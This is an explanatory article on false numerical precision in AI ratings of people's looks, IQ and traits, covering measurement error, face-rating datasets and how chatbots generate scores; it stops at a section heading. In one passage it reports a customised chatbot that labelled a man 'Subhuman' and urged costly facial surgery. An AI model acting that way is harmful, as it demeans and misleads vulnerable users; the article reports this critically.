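# How false numerical precision in AI judgments of people shapes user trust

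## What makes a number about a person falsely precise?

False precision means stating a number more finely than the process that produced it can support. It occurs wherever people report measurements, but AI systems have created new cases. Phone apps and chatbots now score their users' looks, mood, personality, intelligence and career prospects, often to a decimal place, and users usually can't find out where the digits came from. Three lines of research, which developed separately, bear on whether such digits make people believe the scores more than they should. They cover how people react to precise numbers, to automated advice and to verdicts about themselves. All three presuppose an answer to a more basic question, which is when a digit in a measurement is meaningful.

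In *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days*, an opinion piece about face-rating apps for the medical news site MedPage Today, Austria (2026) imagines a 15-year-old who takes a selfie and seconds later gets a rating of 6.3 out of 10 and a list of things to fix. Austria, a nurse by training, tried three such apps but never saw a score because they required a subscription first.

Real products come close to this. *Umax*, a guide entry from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says the app of that name scans a man's face and scores features such as the jawline and eyes "according to its own parameters" of attractiveness and masculinity. Fortune (2024) reported that Umax ran partly on OpenAI's technology and that its founder put subscription revenue at about $500,000 a month. A reporter for The Sunday Telegraph who paid for the app described an overall score out of 100,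 which is as fine-grained as a score out of ten with one decimal place.

Suppose an app gives the boy a 6.3. The ".3" means something only if a face that scores 6.3 differs in some way from one that scores 6.2, and if he would get 6.3 again, or very nearly, from tomorrow's selfie. There would also have to be evidence that the score measures attractiveness and not, say, the quality of his phone. Repeatability already looks doubtful. Perfect Corp, which makes the YouCam Makeup app, warns in its guide that its attractiveness score "moved with the shot, not just with your face" when the guide's writer tried different lighting and angles.

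### Five terms

Everyday speech blurs these conditions together, and measurement specialists have separate words for them.

*Precision* is how finely a number is stated. "23.4 years" is more precise than "about 23". *Accuracy* is how close the number is to the true value, where a true value exists. An app that estimates a 31-year-old woman's age as 23.4 is precise but inaccurate. *Reliability* is how consistent the results are when the same person is scored repeatedly. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018), a guide from the testing organisation ETS, lists the occasion, the edition of the test and the person doing the scoring as things that may vary between repeats. An app that gives a man 6.3 on Monday and 7.1 on Tuesday, from two selfies between which his face hasn't changed, is unreliable.

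A *construct* is the attribute that a score is meant to measure. Extraversion, for example, can't be observed directly, so psychologists infer it from answers to a questionnaire. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) treats an observed score as a "proxy" for the construct and as one draw from all the scores the same person might have got on equivalent versions of the test. *Validity* is how far evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what its maker says it measures. Shoe size, for example, can be measured very reliably but would have no validity as a measure of kindness.

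Validity depends on how a number is interpreted, so the same number can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. The distance between a person's pupils helps an optician but doesn't indicate how charming the person is. Accuracy applies only when there is a true value to compare the number with. An estimate of someone's age can be checked against a birth certificate, but a rating of 6.3 has no such record, so we can assess only its reliability and validity.

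### The band around a score

A short formula converts reliability into points on the scale. The *standard error of measurement* is the typical distance between one observed score and the average of many repeated scores of the same person. *Psychometrics for physicians* explains the idea with a student who sits a test ten times without remembering it or improving: the average of the ten approximates the student's "true score", and the single results scatter around it. Since nobody can test people that way, researchers estimate the scatter from a group:

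standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation is the spread of scores across different people, and reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect repeatability).

Suppose a face app's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.84. The standard error is the standard deviation times the square root of one minus the reliability, which here is 0.4 points. *Standard error of measurement and smallest detectable change*, a paper about a health questionnaire, gives the usual interpretation, which is that the range within one standard error of the observed score has a 68% chance of containing the true score, and the range within two has a 95% chance. At 95%, the boy's 6.3 stands for something between 5.5 and 7.1. Even that "true score" is only the average the app would give him over many selfies, and the app might be measuring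 the wrong thing every time.

A reliability of 0.84 is above the 0.70 threshold at which the same paper counts a questionnaire as reliable. But for the tenths digit to be trustworthy, the band would have to shrink to 0.05 either way, which by the same formula would require a reliability above 0.999.

Comparing people is even harder, because both scores contain error. The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) describes services that compare users' scores in real time to pick a "winner" while viewers mock whoever scored lower. With the invented numbers above, two faces' scores would have to differ by about 1.1 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

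The well-known website Project Implicit used to interpret a visitor's score of 0.35 on its race Implicit Association Test as a "moderate" bias. The test is a timed sorting task, scored from −2 to 2, from which researchers infer attitudes by reaction speed. In *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, Cummins and Hussey (2025) estimated how much each person's score could vary by chance. They randomly resampled the person's recorded trials 2,000 times and rescored each sample. Around a score of 0.35, the 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.68, so the visitor might have had practically no bias or a strong one. Project Implicit has since changed its feedback, and Cummins and Hussey welcome the change.

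They redrew the trials because the standard formula gives everybody the same band, even though some people's scores are steadier than others'. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* explains that a single score cannot reveal how much that person's scores vary, so in practice a group-wide figure stands in for it. The resulting band is rough, but still much better than a decimal alone.

### Three faults that look alike on a screen

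An app can display 23.4, 8.0 and 127 in the same typeface, and each can be falsely precise for a different reason.

Suppose a system estimates from a photograph that someone is 23.4 years old. Age is a real quantity, so the estimate can be checked against a birth date. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) did this for the US standards agency NIST on millions of official photographs. In the August 2025 update, the mean absolute error (the average size of the error, in either direction) for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 1.9 to 10.5 years depending on the algorithm and the set of photos, with most results between 2 and 5. One algorithm's average error was 2.8 years on police mugshots and 10.5 on visa photos. Biometric Update's news report on the May 2026 results, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, describes falling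 errors among the newest algorithms. But NIST's threshold for colouring a result yellow is an average error of 3.5 years, so the estimates are still far from accurate to a tenth of a year.

Hanaoka and colleagues also ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily for years. He aged one day between photos, but the estimates typically changed by one to three years. One algorithm's estimates had a scatter of 2.4 years and an average error of 10.8 years, so it was wrong by roughly the same large amount day after day. It was fairly reliable but very inaccurate, and a standard error of measurement would not have shown the inaccuracy.

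A designer can fix the age estimate by rounding "23.4" to "about 23, and often several years out". This loses nothing, because the dropped digit was noise and the remaining figure is a real measurement.

FaceAnalysis' *Free AI Face Analysis Test & Face Score*, a company web page, shows a sample face rating of 8.0 out of 10 and states that the company trained its model on thousands of photographs rated by 60 people. The number is therefore a prediction of a *consensus rating*, the average of many people's ratings of the same face. Rounding 8.0 to 8 doesn't make it less misleading, because "you are an 8" still presents other people's opinions as a property of the person. The average also hides disagreement. If 30 people rated a face 9 and another 30 rated it 3, the average would be 6, even though nobody gave it a 6.

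Naming the raters corrects the false precision, as in "our 60 raters would probably give this photo about 8". FaceAnalysis partly corrects it by telling users that the score is "not an objective measure of a person", but the same page promises "a more objective score" to anyone who uploads several photos. Extra photos may well make the score steadier, but it is still an estimate of what 60 people liked.

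In a final constructed example, someone who has chatted with a language model for an hour asks it to estimate their IQ, and it replies "127." A real IQ score shows how a person's answers to a standard set of problems compare with those of a large sample who took the same test. In the chat, nobody set problems, counted right answers or consulted a sample, and there were no raters to name. Rounding the estimate to "about 130" makes it vaguer but no better supported.

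A standard error doesn't fix the IQ estimate either. If the user asked the model the same question twenty times and got answers between 125 and 129, the standard error would be small. But it would measure only how consistent the answers are, not whether they have anything to do with intelligence.

Cummins and Hussey call implicit measures "not even imprecise" because the field lacked the tools to estimate how imprecise they were. The phrase nearly fits the guessed IQ, but implicit tests record individual trials, which Cummins and Hussey resampled to estimate a range of uncertainty around each score. No one could work out such a range for the guessed IQ from the chat.

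This is why the guessed IQ differs in kind from the age and the face rating. Those two describe a real measurement or opinion poll inaccurately, so better wording is enough to fix them. Rewording can't fix the IQ because there is no measurement or poll behind it. A chat may well contain clues to ability, such as vocabulary, and researchers could collect conversations, give the same people a proper test, and find out how far off a model's guesses are. If the guesses held up, 127 would become an ordinary measurement with a margin of error, perhaps a wide one, and rounding it would then reflect that error. But someone would first have to do this research on the system in question.

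The boy's 6.3 could be any of these three kinds of number, or a mix of them. PSL, one of the apps that Austria tried, listed roughly 30 scored metrics, including the distance between the pupils and the angle of the jaw. Some of those are lengths and angles that a camera can measure with modest error. Turning them into an attractiveness score requires raters or other evidence, and the apps did not explain how they had defined or validated that score. Austria contrasts this with the screening questionnaire for adolescent depression, where clinicians ask whether the score measures what it should and performs consistently across populations before they trust it. A user looking at the screen cannot tell which kind of number the 6.3 is.

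### Believing a score and acting on it

The effect of a bad score on someone depends partly on whether they believe it and whether they act on it. *Over-trust* is believing or relying on an output more than its quality warrants. *Reliance* is acting on an output, whether or not the person says they trust it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself.

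Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do. In one common design, participants make an estimate, see the AI's advice and then revise their estimate, and the experimenter records how much it changed. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on research into explainable AI, warns that each measure is a poor substitute for the other.

The evidence on automation supports the warning. In a literature review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more; the average correlation was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at mathematics but relied on it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck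 at 2 AM, AI is my only option". *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), however, reports that a three-question trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on AI, though that intention was also self-reported.

These studies tested advice from automated systems, not scores of the user's own face or mind, but they give a reason to interpret experiments on such scores carefully. A teenager can tell an interviewer that face apps are nonsense and start jaw exercises the same evening, and another can fully believe a face score of 6.3 and do nothing about it. Predicting their behavior from a survey of trust would be wrong in both cases.

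*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers on AI-assisted decisions, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). An experimenter can count such cases when the AI estimates a person's age, but not when it gives the person a score of 6.3, because there is no correct score to compare it with. The score can only be judged by the process that produced it. If that process measured nothing, anyone who treats the score as a measurement, even slightly, is over-trusting it.

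## What do face-rating datasets measure?

Developers of dedicated face-rating systems have to get their "correct" answers from people, because there is no objective record of how attractive someone is. They collect photographs, ask people to rate each face, typically with a whole number from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and average the ratings for each face. Then they train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to predict that average from the photograph, and they rescale its output to a scale of ten or a hundred. Since raters typically give whole numbers, the decimals in the final score come from the averaging, prediction and rescaling.

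*SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset for training networks that rate faces. *The Chicago face database* (Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink, 2015) offers psychologists standardised portraits for experiments. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports about a million ratings, collected to model the first impressions that faces make. All the raters judged strangers, and their impressions are what a face score based on these ratings can contain. Nobody received a score, so the studies don't test how people react to precise numbers, automated advice or verdicts about themselves.

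### The photographs and the raters

The SCUT-FBP5500 dataset contains 5,500 front-facing photos of people with neutral expressions, most of them from the internet. The photos show 4,000 Asian and 1,500 Caucasian people aged 15 to 60, half of them women. Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 27 rated every face from 1 to 5, with 5 the most attractive. When a network trained on these ratings scores a 50-year-old woman, it predicts how attractive people aged 18 to 27 would find her.

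Liang and colleagues report correlations of 0.74 to 0.80 among the raters, where 1 means perfect agreement about which faces are more attractive. They don't say whether they compared raters with one another or with the group's average. The difference matters because a rater usually agrees more with the average than with another rater.

Ma and colleagues controlled their pictures much more tightly. They photographed 158 Black and White volunteers aged 18 to 40 in grey T-shirts under fixed lighting, and edited out earrings, piercings and facial hair. The database has since grown to more than 600 people. For the original set, 1,087 raters judged the portraits from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely") on attractiveness and a dozen other qualities. The raters were a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit) with an average age of about 27, and just under half gave their race as White.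 Each rater saw only 10 or 15 faces, so each face had roughly 70 raters.

The instructions given to raters affect what the scores mean. Ma and colleagues told raters to judge each face in relation to others of the same race and gender. If a White man and a Black woman both score 4, they were compared with different groups, so the scores don't show that people find them equally attractive. Liang and colleagues likewise had raters score Asian women, Asian men, Caucasian women and Caucasian men in four separate tasks. An app that puts everyone on one ten-point scale doesn't limit the comparison to people of the same race and gender.

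Peterson and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,004 realistic faces, including children's. They recruited 4,157 raters, about 70% of them White, through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The raters judged the faces on 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to trustworthiness, smartness and belief in God, by moving a slider between two extremes. At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute. The researchers gave them no definitions, so each rater decided what "smart" meant.

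A photograph leaves out how someone moves and talks, and the same face can look different from one picture to another. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) used portraits of 462 people, each with a copy altered by a popular beauty filter. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. Because the filter changed only the pictures, the ratings described the images rather than the people in them.

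### What averaging hides

Suppose the 15-year-old boy's 6.3 came from a system of this kind, and that 60 people had rated his selfie from 1 to 5. Four gave it a 2, thirty-two a 3, twenty-three a 4 and one a 5, for an average of 3.35. Every rater chose a whole number, so the decimals came from dividing the total by 60.

This average is fairly stable. The 60 ratings have a standard deviation of 0.63, which is ordinary: for most faces in SCUT-FBP5500, the ratings had a standard deviation between 0.6 and 0.7. The standard error of an average is the typical distance between the average of one panel and the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give:

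standard error of the average = standard deviation ÷ √(number of raters)

The standard error of the mean rating is 0.63 divided by the square root of 60, or about 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the average rating among people like these raters is roughly 3.2 to 3.5.

Based on the panel's ratings, the next person who sees the selfie has a 53% chance of rating it 3, a 38% chance of rating it 4 and an 8% chance of rating it 2 or 5. Adding more raters would estimate the average more precisely but wouldn't make that person's rating easier to predict.

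Only 0.3% to 0.4% of the ratings in SCUT-FBP5500 were more than 2 points away from the face's average. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratings are reliable, but the test is lenient. If a face averages exactly 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, no rating can be more than 2 points away.

Averaging can also make people seem to agree much more than they do. If the ratings of any two people have a typical correlation *r*, the reliability of the average of *n* raters is:

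reliability of the average = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, the average score from 60 raters has a reliability of 0.98. If they correlate at only 0.2, which means that two people's tastes have little in common, the reliability is still 0.94.

Ma and colleagues used this formula and got a reliability of 0.998 for attractiveness, but they caution that the large number of raters very likely inflated their figures. If they entered all 1,087 raters, 0.998 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between two individual raters. A company could truthfully quote such a reliability, and a user would probably think that nearly everybody agrees about their face.

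### Where the extra digits enter

Liang and colleagues trained three networks on four fifths of the faces and tested them on the remaining fifth, then rotated the groups until they had tested every face. The best network's predictions correlated at 0.90 with the average ratings. Its root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 0.30 points on the five-point scale.

Models that used only facial proportions, measured as 18 ratios between facial distances, predicted raters' opinions less well, with a correlation of at most 0.67 across the whole dataset. An app like PSL, which scores about 30 metrics, may still look more scientific than one that simply predicts what raters liked.

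A network can output a score to any number of decimal places. It learns from the average rating for each face, not from individual ratings such as the four 2s and the one 5 that the boy received. SCUT-FBP5500 also includes the distribution of ratings for each face, so a developer could train a network to predict how much people would disagree. The networks that Liang and colleagues tested predict only the average.

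Rescaling then enlarges the error along with the score. To convert a score from a scale of 1 to 5 to one of 1 to 10, a programmer can subtract 1, multiply by 9/4 and add 1 back. A prediction of 3.35 for the boy would become 6.2875, which an app would display as 6.3. The network's typical error grows from 0.30 to about 0.7 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% range around his score runs from about 5.0 to 7.6, and that range is only for the average score the 60 raters would give him. On a scale of 100, the typical error would be 7 or 8 points.

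On the new scale, a rater's 3 becomes 5.5 and a 4 becomes 7.75, so none of the 60 raters could have given the boy a 6.3.

Developers can also choose where on the new scale an ordinary face should land. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) cites Goshtasbi and colleagues' study of five face-rating websites. All five gave higher scores to AI-generated faces of white women than a panel of surgical residents did, although the websites and residents ranked the faces similarly. Grandas and colleagues, who work for a company that sells beauty advice, report the same pattern in their own comparison of four chatbots with 2,513 human raters. Such a system may predict fairly well which of two faces people would prefer, even when its "7 out of 10" doesn't match a human rater's 7.

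### Shared and personal taste

If Anna rates a face 6 and Ben rates it 3, the gap may reflect a lasting difference in taste or a passing mood. Ben may also give everyone low ratings. Researchers can separate these explanations by having the same people rate the same faces twice. If Anna prefers a particular face both times and other raters don't, her preference counts as personal taste. Differences between faces that appear across all raters count as shared taste.

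Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, did this with 95 heterosexual women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, who rated 100 male faces from 1 to 7 in two sessions a week apart. Half the women followed their own taste. In this group, the variance (a measure of how much the ratings differed) divided as follows:

| Source of the differences | Share of all variance |
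|---|---|
| Some faces get higher ratings from everyone (shared taste) | 44.7% |
| Particular women consistently prefer particular faces (personal taste) | 25.7% |
| Some women give higher ratings to all faces | 9.9% |
| Differences between the two sessions | 1.5% |
| Unexplained | 18.2% |

Leder and colleagues compared the two kinds of taste by dividing the personal part by the sum of the personal and shared parts, which gives 36%. A generous rater may like all the faces more or may just use the scale differently. If generosity counts as personal taste, the share rises to 44%. Their abstract gives a round 40%.

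They took this method from a 2006 study by Hönekopp, which by their account found that shared and personal taste contributed equally. Later accounts of this research give different figures, partly because the percentages are of different totals. *Facial attractiveness*, a review that draws on Hönekopp among others, attributes 25% of the variation to agreement, 25% to individual taste and 50% to judges' own inconsistency. Leaving out the inconsistency gives the same equal split between shared and personal taste.

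Grandas and colleagues write that shared taste accounts for roughly 60% of the variance in both Hönekopp's study and the Vienna study. That figure conflicts with Leder and colleagues' description of Hönekopp's result. It is right for the Vienna data only as a share of the variance due to taste, because shared taste made up less than half of the total variance. Medical News Today reports that a much larger online test by Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and their colleagues, with more than 35,000 participants, found about 50% agreement and 50% disagreement.

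The split between shared and personal taste depends on which faces people rate and how they rate them. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) found that the shared part grew when the faces were more diverse, and also when raters answered yes or no instead of using a scale with several points. Leder and colleagues had picked 50 faces from the more attractive half of a pre-tested set and 50 from the less attractive half, which probably helped people agree. Personal taste plays a larger role in judgments of beauty contestants, who resemble each other more.

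How much raters agree also depends on what they are asked to judge. Albohn and colleagues found that shared taste outweighed personal taste in judgments of masculinity, which people can more or less see, while the reverse was true of trustworthiness. *Individualized models of social judgments and context-dependent representations* (2025) likewise attributes most of the meaningful variance in judgments such as trustworthiness to the individual rater. A score for how trustworthy someone looks therefore leaves out more of what raters think than a score for how masculine they look.

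In the Vienna data, everything in the table except shared taste adds up to a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the seven-point scale. If a face averages 4, the next woman's rating could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.6 to 6.4, which is most of the scale. The spread is wider than in SCUT-FBP5500, even after adjusting for the longer scale. This may be because Liang and colleagues showed about a tenth of the faces twice and asked for another rating when a volunteer's two answers differed too much, which would remove some of the inconsistency.

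### Looking trustworthy and being trustworthy

The slider ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected measure people's impressions of faces. Their models predict these ratings well, accounting for between half and four fifths of the variation in the average ratings for most attributes. The researchers then altered faces to make them look more or less trustworthy, smart or outgoing. In 20 experiments with about 1,000 people, nearly all the alterations shifted raters' impressions in the intended direction.

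When the model edited a face to look smarter, it sometimes added glasses. This is a reasonable way to change an impression, since people associate glasses with intelligence, but wearing glasses doesn't make anyone more intelligent. An app could use the same model to give a user a smartness score of 72, and the score would rise if the user put on glasses.

Peterson and colleagues warn that the impressions in their dataset have "no necessary correspondence to the actual identities, attitudes, or competencies" of the people pictured, and that the ratings reflect biases and stereotypes the raters share. They add that most of the raters were White Americans and that the image generator produced too few Black faces. A network that predicts these ratings more accurately therefore reproduces the stereotypes more closely.

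Impressions could still be partly accurate. Ma and colleagues cite research in which quick judgments of faces correlated with actual personality. Sutherland and Young (2022), however, describe the accuracy of trait impressions from faces as limited at best and call their everyday use problematic. None of the three datasets can show whether the impressions are accurate, because none records whether anyone in it is trustworthy. The people pictured in Peterson and colleagues' dataset don't exist, so they have no trustworthiness to record. To claim that a score measures trustworthiness, a developer would need evidence about how real people behaved, which more face ratings wouldn't provide.

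Face-rating datasets are better suited to measuring attractiveness than trustworthiness, because attractiveness is largely a matter of how other people respond, while a person can look trustworthy without being so. If "attractiveness" means the average first impression that a photograph makes on a certain group, the average of that group's ratings is a valid measure of it.

### What a consensus rating can tell someone

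Such an average reflects a real consensus about how faces rank. In the Vienna experiment, half the women rated the faces as they thought other people would. Their average ratings of the faces correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who followed their own taste, so the two groups put the faces in almost the same order. The women predicting other people's ratings expected them to be kinder, and gave an average of 3.79, compared with 2.97 in the other group.

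First impressions also have consequences. Peterson and colleagues cite research linking them to election results and sentencing decisions, and someone choosing a profile picture has good reason to care how strangers will react to it. In Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?*, Stefan Uddenberg, one of the researchers behind the million ratings, suggests that a wedding photographer with a hundred shots of a couple could use the team's model to pick the ones that give the right impression. The photographer wouldn't need to believe that the model had measured the couple's character.

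FaceAnalysis, the service with the sample score of 8.0, similarly advises users to treat the score as a rough guide when comparing their own photos, and not to compare people across demographic groups. It also warns that studio portraits, filters and retouching can distort the score because the company trained its model only on natural, bare-faced photos. Its description of thousands of photographs and 60 raters would fit SCUT-FBP5500, but the company doesn't name its dataset, so the match may be a coincidence. The company could not have freely used the Chicago portraits, because the University of Chicago's *Chicago Face Database* page limits their use to non-commercial research.

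The advice is sensible, and the warning about demographic groups suits datasets whose raters judged each group separately. But a good result on a dataset like SCUT-FBP5500 wouldn't show that a network can rank two photos of the same person. Liang and colleagues tested how well their networks predict ratings of faces that differ far more than two selfies do. The network's errors might largely cancel out when the same face appears in both photos, or they might be larger than the small difference between them. To find out, a company would have to collect human ratings of several photos per person and check whether the photos people prefer get higher scores. Without such a test, a user whose photos score 7.9 and 8.1 has little reason to choose the second.

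Even a perfect consensus rating of someone's face would be a poor guide to what one particular person will think of them. *Face evaluation*, a review by researchers who introduced models of average impressions more than 15 years ago, argues that understanding complex judgments requires models of individual raters. An app that scores a selfie has no information about the person its user hopes to impress.

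## Where does a chatbot's score of a person come from?

People also get scores from general-purpose chatbots, which companies build to write about almost anything rather than to predict a panel's ratings. An extreme case was Looksmaxxing GPT, a version of ChatGPT that an independent developer customised to rate faces. ("Looksmaxxing" is slang for doing everything possible to look better.) VICE's *You Can Use ChatGPT for Looksmaxxing, but You'll Regret It* cites a Business Insider figure of more than 700,000 conversations with the chatbot. White's *OpenAI featured chatbot is pushing extreme surgeries to "subhuman" men* reports that it ranked sixth in the Lifestyle section of OpenAI's page of custom chatbots and that it classified one man from a headshot as "Subhuman – PSL 2.5–3.0".

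PSL is a scale from 0 to 10. White traces the name to three early forums for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, while VICE takes the letters to stand for "Physical Sexual Attractiveness". The chatbot recommended facial surgery costing $50,000 to $200,000, which it said could raise the man's score to 7 or 7.5. OpenAI at first refused to act on complaints but later took the chatbot down.

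A chatbot can write a range like the man's 2.5 to 3.0 the same way it writes a single number, without measuring any spread, so the range may not be a margin of error, though it looks like one. To find a real margin for his score, someone would have had to submit the photo many times and see how much the answers varied. Researchers have since done this with other chatbots, but their experiments tested the scores, not how users react to them.

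### How a model arrives at a 7

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word, a digit or another short piece of text) at a time. At each step, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and the software around it picks one. *DEL* (2026), a paper on how models learn numbers, notes that models typically produce numbers this way too. A multimodal model does the same when its input includes an image. When someone uploads a selfie and asks for a rating out of ten, "7" is a likely continuation of the photo and the question.

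A chatbot's training determines which scores it is likely to give. Models of this kind learn from hundreds of millions or billions of online images, paired with the text that appeared beside them. Grandas and colleagues therefore expect a chatbot's score to reflect, at least partly, how people have described similar-looking faces. This is an inference from research on open models, because the makers of commercial models don't disclose their training data.

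Training a chatbot's model to predict the next token does not fit it to a rating scale. After each prediction, the training software computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a web page says "7" and the model had given "7" a probability of 0.6. The penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, whether the model put the other 0.4 on "6" or on "2". *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) proposes a different penalty because the usual one ignores the distance between numbers. By contrast, a network fitted to face ratings usually incurs a larger penalty for a larger error.

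Chatbots learn from people's writing that 6 is close to 7, and their scores of faces are far from random. But ordinary text training doesn't tie a chatbot's 7 to what a panel of raters would mean by 7. Chatbots also have no stored comparison group like the one behind an IQ test, so a chatbot that calls a face "above average" hasn't ranked it against a set of faces.

When a chatbot writes "6.3", the 3 is just another likely token, not the result of averaging a panel's ratings. It can still be useful sometimes. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), a study of grading research articles, found that encouraging fractional scores can bring a model's ranking closer to human judgements, though this varies between models. The fractions may separate articles that would otherwise all get the same whole number. Someone would have to test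 whether they do the same for faces.

### Why the same photo can get another number

Suppose the 15-year-old boy gives his selfie to a chatbot that answers in whole numbers, and the model assigns probabilities of 10% to a 5, 35% to a 6, 45% to a 7 and 10% to an 8. Chatbots usually pick an answer at random according to such probabilities. A 7 is the most likely score, but two runs with the same photo would give different scores about two times in three.

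A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most probable token, so the boy would get a 7 almost every time. His score would look much steadier, although the model would still assign a 35% probability to a 6.

Researchers can sometimes retrieve these hidden probabilities. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o rated how similar pairs of rocks looked, from 1 to 9. For each pair, the researchers averaged the 20 most probable answers, weighted by probability. The same calculation for the boy gives 6.55, and those decimals at least summarise how the model's probabilities were spread.

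A written answer can also leave out a judgment that the model came close to giving. In one example from *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model listed ten emotions for a face and left out elation, which three of four experts had seen there. Yet its probability of answering "yes" to elation was higher for that face than for 84% of the images.

Scores can also vary from photo to photo. According to VICE, a Business Insider reporter got a 5 from Looksmaxxing GPT for a picture without makeup and a better rating, "High-Tier Becky", for one with lipstick and better lighting. The lipstick, the lighting or chance may have caused the change.

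### Favoured numbers

Models are also biased toward certain numbers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same 2,284 answers to mathematics, coding and writing tasks, changing only the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, the model gave 79% of the answers the top score of 5.0. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5% of the answers. As a percentage of the scale's range, the most common score fell from 100 to 80.

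Telling the model to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer largely solved the problem in mathematics. On one mathematics benchmark, the instruction cut the share of grades that differed by more than 10 percentage points from those on the 0-to-5 scale from 65% to 3%. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, where graders have to use more judgement, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. Scoring a face is probably closer to grading open-ended requests, because a face can't be fully correct in the way a mathematics answer can.

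The range from 6.2 to 7.2 was an extreme test, but the choice between ordinary scales also affects scores. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. They changed one feature at a time: the number of points, whether the scale included negative numbers, or whether it allowed decimals. Each change moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and put roughly a fifth of the texts in a different third of the scale. Detailed scoring criteria didn't reduce the effect. If scores of people behaved similarly, changing the scale could move a rating by the equivalent of nearly one point out of ten.

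Models differ in the scores they give most often. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviews of scientific papers, found that Gemma gave more 7s and 8s than human reviewers did, while DeepSeek's scores clustered at 2 and 8. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation* reports a strong tendency to award research articles three stars and notes that the cause is not yet understood. All these studies concern texts, so they show how models handle numbers but not how large the effect is for a selfie.

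### Four chatbots and 2,513 people

Grandas and colleagues compared how chatbots and people rate the attractiveness of faces. They took 102 front-facing portraits from a public collection, the Face Research Lab London Set, which 2,513 people had already rated on a scale from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). The researchers then asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 to rate the portraits on the same scale. Each request contained a single face, and the model had no memory of the others.

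The four models rated the faces 4.71 on average, and people rated them 3.02. People placed the typical portrait about a point below the scale's midpoint of 4, while the models placed it above.

The models did much better at ranking the faces. The researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the faces in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Ratings from three of the models correlated with the average human rating at 0.74 to 0.76, and Grok's at 0.58. One person's ratings typically correlated at 0.59 with the average of everyone else's.

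That comparison favours the models, because each person rated a face once while the researchers averaged between 6 and 41 runs per model. A chatbot user normally sees one run. Multiplying each correlation by the square root of the ratio of single-run reliability to the reliability of the average gives a rough estimate of the correlation for one run. The estimates are 0.63 to 0.69 for the three better models, still a little above the single human, and only 0.34 for Grok.

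Grandas and colleagues also calculated an agreement measure that falls when two raters use different parts of the scale. Agreement was typically 0.27 between two people and between 0.08 and 0.19 between a model and a person. People rated men 0.65 points lower than comparable women, while the models rated them only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower, so the models overrated men by about half a point more than women. Subtracting 1.7 from every model score would therefore not turn the scores into human ratings.

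The beauty-advice company Qoves employs the researchers and paid for the study, and it may benefit if general chatbots look unreliable. However, the photographs and human ratings were public, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting the models' scores. The results cover only four versions of products that companies update often.

In earlier work, *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, Kramer (2025) also found medium to large associations between ChatGPT's attractiveness ratings and people's. Dolan (2025) gives the figures in *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*. ChatGPT's ratings of 40 faces had a correlation of about 0.52 with the average ratings from 63 people. ChatGPT's two sets of ratings correlated with each other at 0.64, compared with 0.74 when people rated the faces twice.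 Grandas and colleagues suggest that their own higher correlations come partly from averaging many runs.

According to Grandas and colleagues, the five face-rating websites that Goshtasbi and colleagues tested gave similarly generous scores but used more of the scale than the general chatbots did, perhaps because the websites' makers had tuned them to do so.

### Why one model needed 41 runs

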